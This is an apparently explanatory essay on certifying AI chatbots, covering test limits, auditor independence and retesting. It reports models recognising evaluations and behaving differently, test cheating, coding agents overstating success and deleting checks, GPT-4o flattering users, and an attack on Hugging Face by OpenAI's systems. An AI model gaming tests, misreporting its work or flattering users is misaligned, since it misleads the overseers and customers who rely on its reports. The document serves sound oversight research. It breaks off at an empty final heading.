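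Drug trials can give the wrong answer. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that people who volunteer for studies may differ from those who later take the drug, and that an average can hide a group that reacts badly. Chatbot testers face a larger version of this problem, because a general chatbot may receive any sentence in any language, while a blood-pressure pill has one purpose and a limited range of doses.

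Medicines also have no equivalent of the hostile user. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but patients don't look for ways to make a painkiller poisonous and publish them for others to use. Researchers can therefore treat the patients in a trial as a sample of future patients, whereas people testing a chatbot's safeguards can't assume that future attackers will behave like the ones in the test.

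The way regulators approve medicines suits narrow AI products best. A chatbot that answers common debt questions could be approved for a stated use after a trial with realistic customers and a comparison with human advisers, then monitored. The same approach suits a broad claim such as "this model is safe" very poorly. Regulators do not approve a medicine as safe for any illness at any dose, even when they understand it much better than anyone understands a language model.

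### What a certifier could sign

A certifier can judge some claims from behaviour alone. Others require access to the system, or an explanation that nobody can yet provide.

| Claim | Is testing from outside enough? | What the certifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A makes fewer mistakes than chatbot B on these tasks | Yes | The same tasks for both, and a few hundred runs of each if the gap is large |
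| At most 6 per cent of answers to common debt questions are wrong | Yes | Realistic questions and competent markers |
| Serious failures occur in fewer than one in a million ordinary conversations | In principle | About 3 million clean trials and a marker that rarely misses a failure |
| The reason in a refusal notice affected the decision | No | Access to the scoring model, to run altered applications |
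| The agent cannot refund more than £50 | No | Inspection of the software that enforces the limit |
| No wording will make the chatbot help with a cyberattack | No | An explanation of the model that nobody yet has |
| The model will behave equally well in situations unlike the test | No | The same |

The refund limit shows how a company can sometimes avoid having to explain its model. If the agent can only request a refund, and a short conventional program rejects any request above £50, the certifier can read that program and check that there is no way round it, without understanding the model. Customers might still talk the agent into refunds they don't deserve, but each would be £50 or less.

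No simple program can recognise every request for help with a cyberattack, so this approach does not work for the claim about wording. A certifier could still report how much effort went into the search: "Six specialists spent 400 hours trying to make this version help with a cyberattack, and did not succeed." That gives a buyer some idea of how hard it would be to get such help. The certifier should not shorten this to "cannot help with cyberattacks", because another specialist might succeed quickly.

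## Is the tested system the one the customer gets?

Even a thoroughly tested chatbot may behave differently for customers than it did for the certifier. The model may detect that it is being tested and respond differently, the maker may submit a special version, or the product may change after the certifier has finished.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Researchers often measure it by showing a model old conversations and asking which ones came from tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. One question was whether somebody wanted the answer for a practical task or to measure performance.

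Li's team mainly reports the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. Li's team adapted its method from Needham and colleagues, who in 2025 measured scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

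These figures show how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. A model helping a customer with debts may not make that distinction unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, and its results partly reflect things unrelated to testing. For instance, all the models rated conversations written by Anthropic's Claude as more like real use than those written by rival models.

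Certifiers can't count on a model to mention its suspicions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In all six, a simple measure of that activity could separate test questions from real users' messages fairly well, with scores above 0.7. But when the researchers collected 3,000 answers from each model, at least 93.9 per cent of every model's answers gave no sign that it suspected a test. (The internal signal may partly reflect how test questions are worded, which a model could register without thinking of a test.)

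### Does recognition change behaviour?

Even imperfect recognition of tests could distort a certificate. Suppose a chatbot spots 80 per cent of test conversations and mistakes 20 per cent of real ones for tests, which is roughly what a score of 0.89 allows. It gives bad advice in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes for tests and in 10 per cent of the others. The certifier would measure 2.8 per cent bad advice, while customers would get 8.2 per cent. If the chatbot behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested, the two rates would be equal.

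Evidence on whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test is much less consistent than evidence on whether they recognise one. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*) altered the internal activity of three models to make them more or less inclined to think of tests. They then gave the models harmful tasks that required tools. The table shows how many of the tasks each model carried out when the scenario was presented as real.

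| Model | More aware of tests | Unaltered | Less aware of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 36% | 29% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 28% | 12% | 9% |

Qwen3 did twice as much harm when it was less aware of being tested, so an ordinary safety test could make it look safer than it is. The other two models did more harm when they were more aware, possibly because they treated the task as an exercise and did what the examiner seemed to want.

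Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern to Qwen3. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic weakened the model's internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in tests and in comparable real work. The models did long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. A model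 can therefore fail a safety test because it misidentified what the test measured.

Newer models may respond more to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes adding one line to a task on which Anthropic's models tend to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They also fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line revealed what the test measured.

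*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator read the model's internal activity during safety audits, and an AI judge scored what it found. In 43 per cent of the audits, the judge concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made. A certifier would need to know that before adjusting a test result.

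Other work points to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. The paper still calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", which would include a certifier's tests.

Nobody can yet offer a standard correction for this, because even the direction of the effect depends on the model and the test. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. A certifier in that position should also decline, even if the client has already paid.

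### What Volkswagen did

Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests with software that detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In an official test the wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers, and the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. On the road, the software cut back the pollution controls, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

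The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's cheating were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary driving, using portable equipment carried in the cars. The results, published in 2014, showed that the two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, depending on the car and the route, although both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted cheating in September 2015 after American regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models.

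Road testing worked because the software relied on a few physical signs of a laboratory, and driving on a road removed all of them. A language model can pick up any sign of a test in the text it reads, so a tester can't be sure of having removed them all.

Volkswagen's engineers also deliberately wrote software that treated tests differently. Investigators could read the code and the company's emails, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. A language model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone programming it to. Heidari and colleagues found that two models already distinguished tests from real use before their developers had trained them to follow instructions, and did so more clearly afterwards. Li and colleagues note that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

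An honest developer could therefore sell a model that behaves better in tests than in use, without intending or noticing it. That affects who is to blame but makes no difference to a customer who gets bad advice. A company that measured a large gap and kept advertising the certificate would be acting much more like Volkswagen.

### A special version for the judges

Makers of ordinary goods can cheat by sending a laboratory a hand-picked sample, which is one reason certifiers inspect factories. Meta did something similar with Llama 4, though it disclosed part of what it had done.

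In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had come second on LMArena, a public ranking. Visitors to LMArena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta mentioned in the announcement that the high score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and which differed from the version that people could download. Users noticed that the experimental version gave longer, chattier answers full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena also changed its rules and added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

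Outsiders could discover this because Meta let anyone download the released model and compare it with the tested one. Most leading chatbots run only on their makers' computers, so outsiders can't make the same comparison unless the maker gives them access to both versions.

A maker can also gain by submitting many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere and several universities, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on LMArena before the release. Even if all 27 were equally good, some would score higher than others by luck. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of the 27 would score about 20 points too high on average. A certifier should therefore report the number of failed attempts.

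### The product changes after the test

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then relied on. The new version flattered people. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and supported somebody who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The company later explained that the new training gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward an answer that agrees with them. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked for flattery, and it released the update.

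A certificate issued in March would have described a product that hundreds of millions of people no longer had. Even a retest in late April would have missed the problem if it had included only factual questions.

A chatbot can also change even if its maker does nothing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that people find uses nobody anticipated, and that many harms appear only as people interact with the system. A certifier could test a budgeting assistant thoroughly on household bills and still not know how it responds to a customer who starts asking about gambling.

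### Two customers, two products

Many chatbots remember earlier conversations or let users set preferences. OpenAI said that in some cases memory had made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. A tester with a new account would not have seen this. Somebody who has told a debt chatbot for months that he hates talking to advisers may get different advice than a new user who asks the same question.

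Customers can get different systems for other reasons too. Paying users may get a better model, and some products send easy questions to a cheaper one. Companies also test new versions on some customers first. If 5 per cent of accounts have the new version, a tester with ten accounts has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing it.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A chatbot that is available in eight languages, on free and paid plans, in an app and on a website, and with memory on or off has 64 versions. At 600 questions each, the certifier would have to mark 38,400 answers. It could instead test the most common version fully, sample the others, and build up chat histories in a few accounts before the test. The certificate should list the kinds of account the testers used.

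### Buying anonymously

Consumer Reports buys products without revealing that it is the buyer, which works well against makers that would supply a special version for testing. A maker that can't tell which accounts belong to testers can't single them out for a better version. If Meta's ranking had tested the released model through ordinary customers' access, it would not have included the experimental version.

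A model can infer from the questions that it is being tested, even if the tester uses an anonymous customer account. Similarly, a secret shopper who bought a Volkswagen and put it on laboratory rollers would have got a false result, because every car had the software that detected such tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a published test of web research from the task itself and obtained the answers.

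Anonymous testers also see only the versions that customers can already buy, so they can't test an update before its release. A certifier who wants to do that has to accept a copy from the maker, who might again supply a special version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check that the system they evaluated matches the one in use, including its settings. An auditor inside the company could compare digital fingerprints of the two model files, then check the instructions and filters separately. An outsider could ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers.

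### Test cases drawn from real use

The closest equivalent of driving on the road is to test a model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers used recent conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. For 11 kinds of misbehaviour, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of these, the simulation gave a better forecast than assuming that the old model's rate would continue.

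In these tests, the models also suspected they were being tested about as often as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. That removes much of the recognition problem, because a model can hardly behave differently in tests it can't tell from ordinary use. It doesn't help with requests too rare to appear in the sample, or with requests people will only start making next year.

Outside certifiers would struggle to copy the method. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share users' conversations with independent researchers because the conversations are private. A bank's customers would object even more to having their conversations about debt used as test questions. An auditor could run the test inside the company without taking the conversations away, or volunteers could donate theirs. But people who volunteer may have easier problems than those who are ashamed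 of their debts, and the test would then make the chatbot look better than it is.

A certifier with access to a model's internals can also look for differences between its behaviour in tests and its behaviour with customers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it behave in the test as it did with real users. Because the researchers had built in that difference themselves, a certifier could not assume that the same adjustment would reveal an unknown one.

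### Versions, expiry dates and retests

The simplest way to keep a certificate accurate after the system changes is to name the tested version on it, though that version may soon no longer be sold. A product name is not precise enough, since "GPT-4o" referred to the model both before and after the update that made it flatter users. The certifier needs a version number that changes whenever the model, its instructions or its filters do.

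An expiry date is easy for customers to understand and limits how old the evidence can be, but it doesn't depend on how much the product has changed. OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within a week, so even a one-month certificate could have stayed valid throughout.

Under Brundage and colleagues' rule that findings lapse when their assumptions fail, a certificate would list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. It would also define which changes are big enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it. Companies would warn auditors about planned changes. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

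They also want auditors to check faster-changing things more often. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happens, and automatically monitor settings and everyday behaviour.

It is hard to decide which changes to a system matter enough to require a new test. Brundage and colleagues admit that AI has no agreed threshold for this, as financial auditing does, and that changes in behaviour may be subtle or gradual. The certifier cannot leave the decision to the company either, because a company that doesn't foresee a fault may both consider the update that causes it minor and fail to test for it. It is safer to run at least a short test after every change that could affect the system's answers.

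### Watching the product in use

Monitoring after sale avoids the problem of artificial tests because the evidence comes from real work. It can also reveal faults nobody thought to test for. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) describes Transluce's study of 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software, taken from a public collection and its own staff's work. In about 2 per cent of sessions an agent seriously overstated its success, and in about 2 per cent it evaded checks on its work. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

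Two per cent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions, enough to study what went wrong. But the people who publish their sessions may not be typical, and few people publish their conversations with a bank. For most products, only the company has the records, so it would have to give the certifier regular samples, or at least counts of complaints and corrected answers.

Monitoring also finds faults only after customers have run into them. That may be acceptable if a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, but not if it tells a tenant to ignore an eviction notice. Monitoring can therefore supplement pre-release testing but can't replace it.

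Once its delayed requirements take effect, the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no general requirement to check that an AI system in use still meets the conditions of its approval. A private certifier could require such checks by contract and withdraw its mark if the company stopped sending data.

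### A certificate issued in January

Suppose Marlow, the debt chatbot, receives a new certificate on 11 January, and the bank updates the chatbot on the first of every month. The standard still allows up to 6 per cent of answers to be wrong. The certifier runs a full test of 600 questions when the underlying model changes, and a short test of 150 when the bank changes only the instructions or filters. Ten or more wrong answers in the short test trigger a full one.

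| Date | What the bank changes | What the certifier does | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Nothing | Full test: 18 of 600 answers wrong (3 per cent) | Issued for version 5.0 |
| 1 February | The colours of the chat window | Reads the bank's notice | Still valid |
| 1 March | The instructions, for a friendlier tone | Short test: 5 of 150 wrong | Extended to version 5.2 |
| 1 April | The underlying model | Suspends the certificate and runs a full test: 51 of 600 wrong (8.5 per cent) | Withdrawn |
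| 1 May | The model again, to correct the faults | Full test: 21 of 600 wrong (3.5 per cent) | New certificate for version 5.4 |

An ordinary one-year certificate would have stayed on display throughout April, when Marlow was giving nearly three times as many wrong answers as in January. A certificate that lapsed after any change would have ended in February because of a new colour. Quarterly retests like AIUC-1's would have caught the bad model around 11 April, but nobody would have tested the March version while customers were using it.

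If the bank changes only the instructions each month for the rest of the year, Marlow will need three full tests and eight short ones. At five minutes an answer, marking them will take 250 hours, compared with 600 hours for twelve full tests.

However, the short test often misses smaller changes. If an update raises the true rate of wrong answers from 3 to 10 per cent, the test will detect the increase about 94 times in 100. If the rate rises only to the limit of 6 per cent, the test will detect it about 4 times in 10. The certifier can catch more of these smaller changes by adding up the results of several short tests, as long as the updates between them were minor.

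Questions about debt law aren't enough to test the March update. A friendlier Marlow might get every fact right and still congratulate a customer on borrowing from a payday lender to pay a credit card bill. Because an update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic, the certifier should also include test customers who propose bad ideas and check whether Marlow objects.

Customers also need to know that Marlow's certificate no longer applies. A leaflet printed in January would still carry the mark in April, but the mark in the chat window could link to the certifier's website, which would show the change from 1 April.

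## Who pays the certifier, and who checks it?

When Marlow failed its test in April, the certifier withdrew a certificate that the bank had paid for. If the bank wants to avoid another bad result, it can hire a different certifier in May. Most certifiers and auditors have this problem, because the companies they examine choose and pay them.

### How clients find lenient examiners

A client can shop around for a pass even if every certifier is honest. Suppose Marlow gets 7 per cent of answers wrong and the standard allows 6. In a fair test of 600 questions, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the bank hires five certifiers separately and shows customers only a favourable result, its chance of at least one pass rises to about 65 per cent. Once certifiers know that clients compare them, a reputation for leniency also brings in business.

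A company can also ask for a narrow test that avoids its product's worst faults, or hire a firm to assess safeguards that the firm helped to design. Desai argues that the firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny in the second case. AIUC, for example, helps applicants improve their safeguards and then tests them. Its insurance business may give it a reason to test rigorously, since an insurer loses money when an insured agent fails.

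The hope of repeat business can influence an examiner without anyone mentioning it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI, which has few large developers. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord would get at least a sixth of its income (nearly 17 per cent) from one of them.

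### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke.

The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, and some auditors evidently skipped the measurements.

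Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
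- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

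Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors put 73 per cent of their readings just under the limit, where the colleges found 19 per cent. Such a reading lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, to roughly one in twenty. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

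Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28 per cent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports mostly changed the behaviour of plants that risked severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

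Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Two laboratories can measure the same smoke with the same instruments, but two debt advisers may honestly disagree about whether an AI's answer is good enough, so an accuracy bonus for AI certifiers would need questions with clear answers.

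Gujarat's regulator approved a revised scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. The plants again pay for their audits, but software now assigns the auditors at random and the price is fixed, so the plants can no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. Who controls the choice of auditor and the fee seems to matter more than who provides the money.

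### PIP's breast implants

Fair payment doesn't help if the certifier checks the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about a million substandard breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). PIP used a silicone gel that it had not declared to TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified its implants.

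TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the certifier's side. PIP showed auditors extensive records of the approved gel and hid any evidence of the unapproved one. TÜV's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a maker's business records. French criminal courts found that TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud.

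French civil courts have been less forgiving. In February 2021 an appeal court found that TÜV should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 because their documents didn't show that they had the model TÜV had certified, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

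*Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that in May 2023 France's highest civil court held that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. TÜV stresses in its statement that the same court overturned all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the case to another court. In 2024 the highest court again considered the subject and found the certifier open to liability because surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, could have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

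These lawsuits act as a check on certifiers, but a slow one. The fraud came to light in 2010, and courts were still ruling on TÜV's responsibility 14 years later.

An AI auditor could look for discrepancies like the one between the gel and the implants. Suppose the bank's records show that staff reviewed 9,000 of Marlow's conversations last month, but the bank employs only two reviewers. Each would have had to review a conversation about every two minutes of the working month. An auditor who checked only that the bank had a review policy and completed forms would miss this.

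### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use relatively little energy. In 2009 and 2010 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

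One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The application called it "sleek, durable, easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". The automated system did not flag it because the energy figures were plausible, and officials said that probably nobody had read the description. The programme approved another invented product, a computer monitor, within 30 minutes. Real companies tried to buy from two of the invented manufacturers after finding them on the programme's list.

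Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a fan after the designated testing organisation told them it had never tested it. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. But they approved an air cleaner that was shown on its invented manufacturer's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The air cleaner had to meet a UL safety standard, and officials accepted the manufacturer's emailed assurance that it did without checking with UL.

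The programme has since become much stricter. ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification* says that a recognised laboratory must now test every product and a recognised certifier must review it before it can carry the label. Certifiers also have a sample of products retested each year. According to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*, the Environmental Protection Agency can nominate up to half the sample, certifiers pick the rest at random, and they must report any failure within two business days. Certifiers still charge the brands fees, but the brands don't decide which products to retest.

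### Five ways to pay for certification

AI assessors currently rely on a mix of charitable funding and payments from AI companies. An appendix to Brundage and colleagues' paper lists several alternatives. The table compares the main ones with the usual arrangement and with how consumer magazines work.

| Who pays? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, directly | Certification can start as soon as a company wants it | Certifiers may compete by being lenient or cheap |
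| Subscribers and donors | The tester doesn't need the maker's approval | Money is limited, and so is access to private information |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to look for harms they don't insure |
| The whole industry, through a levy | No single company can stop the money | Somebody has to make companies pay |
| A central pool that also assigns examiners | A company can't choose its examiner or bargain over the fee | The managers of the pool have a lot of power |

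Brundage and colleagues focus particularly on having insurers or regulators pay the certifier, because both want accurate results more than satisfied clients. But they do not recommend any one payment arrangement, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. By the end of 2026, they want to see research on the question and progress towards replacing the current arrangement.

Insurers helped pay for UL's first laboratory, but AI harms are harder to insure than fires. If Marlow fails to tell a customer that she can challenge a decision, the customer may lose money without making a claim, so the bank's insurer loses nothing. Insurers have also asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay for tests of it.

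A levy could raise useful amounts without being a heavy burden, though deciding who spends the money is harder than raising it. A levy of 0.1% on a developer's annual revenue of $5 billion would raise $5 million, enough to employ 20 specialists at $250,000 each.

Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They would rely on private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

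The clearinghouse would copy two parts of the Gujarat experiment, a central source of money and an outsider who assigns the auditors. But the fee would be optional. Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, and the law allowed the state to close those that did not, though about 30 per cent still failed to submit one each year. An AI company that expected a bad report could stay out, unless customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on an audit from the clearinghouse.

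Companies could also set up a fund themselves to pay for assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independent manager, which would reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. Assessors would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The plan also mentions the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve a decision. The fund could start without legislation, but its members could stop contributing.

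### California's rule on fees

Under California's SB 813, the maker of an AI system chooses and pays its own auditor. The law, as GovBuddy reproduces it, lets an IVO (an auditor the state will designate) charge a company "reasonable market rates" but bars it from accepting terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the result.

This rules out paying the auditor a bonus for a pass, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the client. Suppose an IVO charges $200,000 a year, and a satisfied client would stay for five years. If the IVO reports a serious fault in the first year, it still receives that year's $200,000, as the law intends. But if the client then goes elsewhere, the IVO loses the other $800,000.

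"Market rates" may not be high enough either. In Gujarat, the market rate for an audit was well below the cost of taking the measurements, because plants wanted cheap reports and nobody checked the reports. A Californian company could similarly pay an IVO $15,000 for work that would cost $60,000 to do properly, and both would comply with the rule on fees.

The state agency could address this when it writes its criteria. It could require multiyear contracts that the client can't cancel after a bad report, or ask applicants what share of their income comes from each client.

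### Access, jobs and shares

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access to its models. METR says it takes no funding from leading AI developers, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid or soften critical findings to keep access to the next model.

Some evaluators depend less than others on access to AI developers. Buck, of Redwood Research, writes that losing the organisation's official relationships with them would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Such an evaluator can be blunter, though it may also have less access.

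If a company refuses access, evaluators could assume the worst. Brundage and colleagues favour this when the company gives no adequate reason for refusing, and financial auditors follow similar rules. But Buck reports that some people at Google DeepMind said AI Lab Watch's ratings of AI companies were less credible because it had initially given Google a low score for security on the grounds that Google had disclosed little about it. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting "no evidence provided" separately from "evidence of poor security".

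An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company also has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work there may be judging friends or decisions they helped to make. Many AI experts own shares in these companies, and can't easily sell them if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move from AI companies to auditors or the reverse. If long waits would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task for the audit without leading it.

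### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026 these ties became a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

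The critics can point to specific ties between evaluators and AI companies. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating what models can do. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations that specialise in outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend, spouse or former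 colleague at an AI company might leave nobody competent to do the work.

Evaluators who are too close to AI companies would tend to play down danger, while those who already believe that AI threatens humanity would tend to exaggerate it. METR's published work doesn't clearly fit either pattern, since METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning but also agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low. This doesn't rule out bias, particularly in what METR chooses to investigate, because a group worried about human extinction may spend little time on problems such as unfair loan decisions.

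Other candidates also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large American defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI for clients. It has argued that many current evaluations focus too much on performance, but it would benefit from a larger market for its services. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. The reviewers would be experts with strong reasons to find faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and copy their rivals' ideas. The laboratories compete so fiercely that they are unlikely to agree to this.

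Having evaluators with different backgrounds examine the same evidence would be more useful. If METR and a defence contractor both found that a company's monitoring missed half of the test attacks, the finding would be hard to dismiss as the product of one group's beliefs. If they disagreed, readers could see which assumptions caused the disagreement.

### Checking the certifiers

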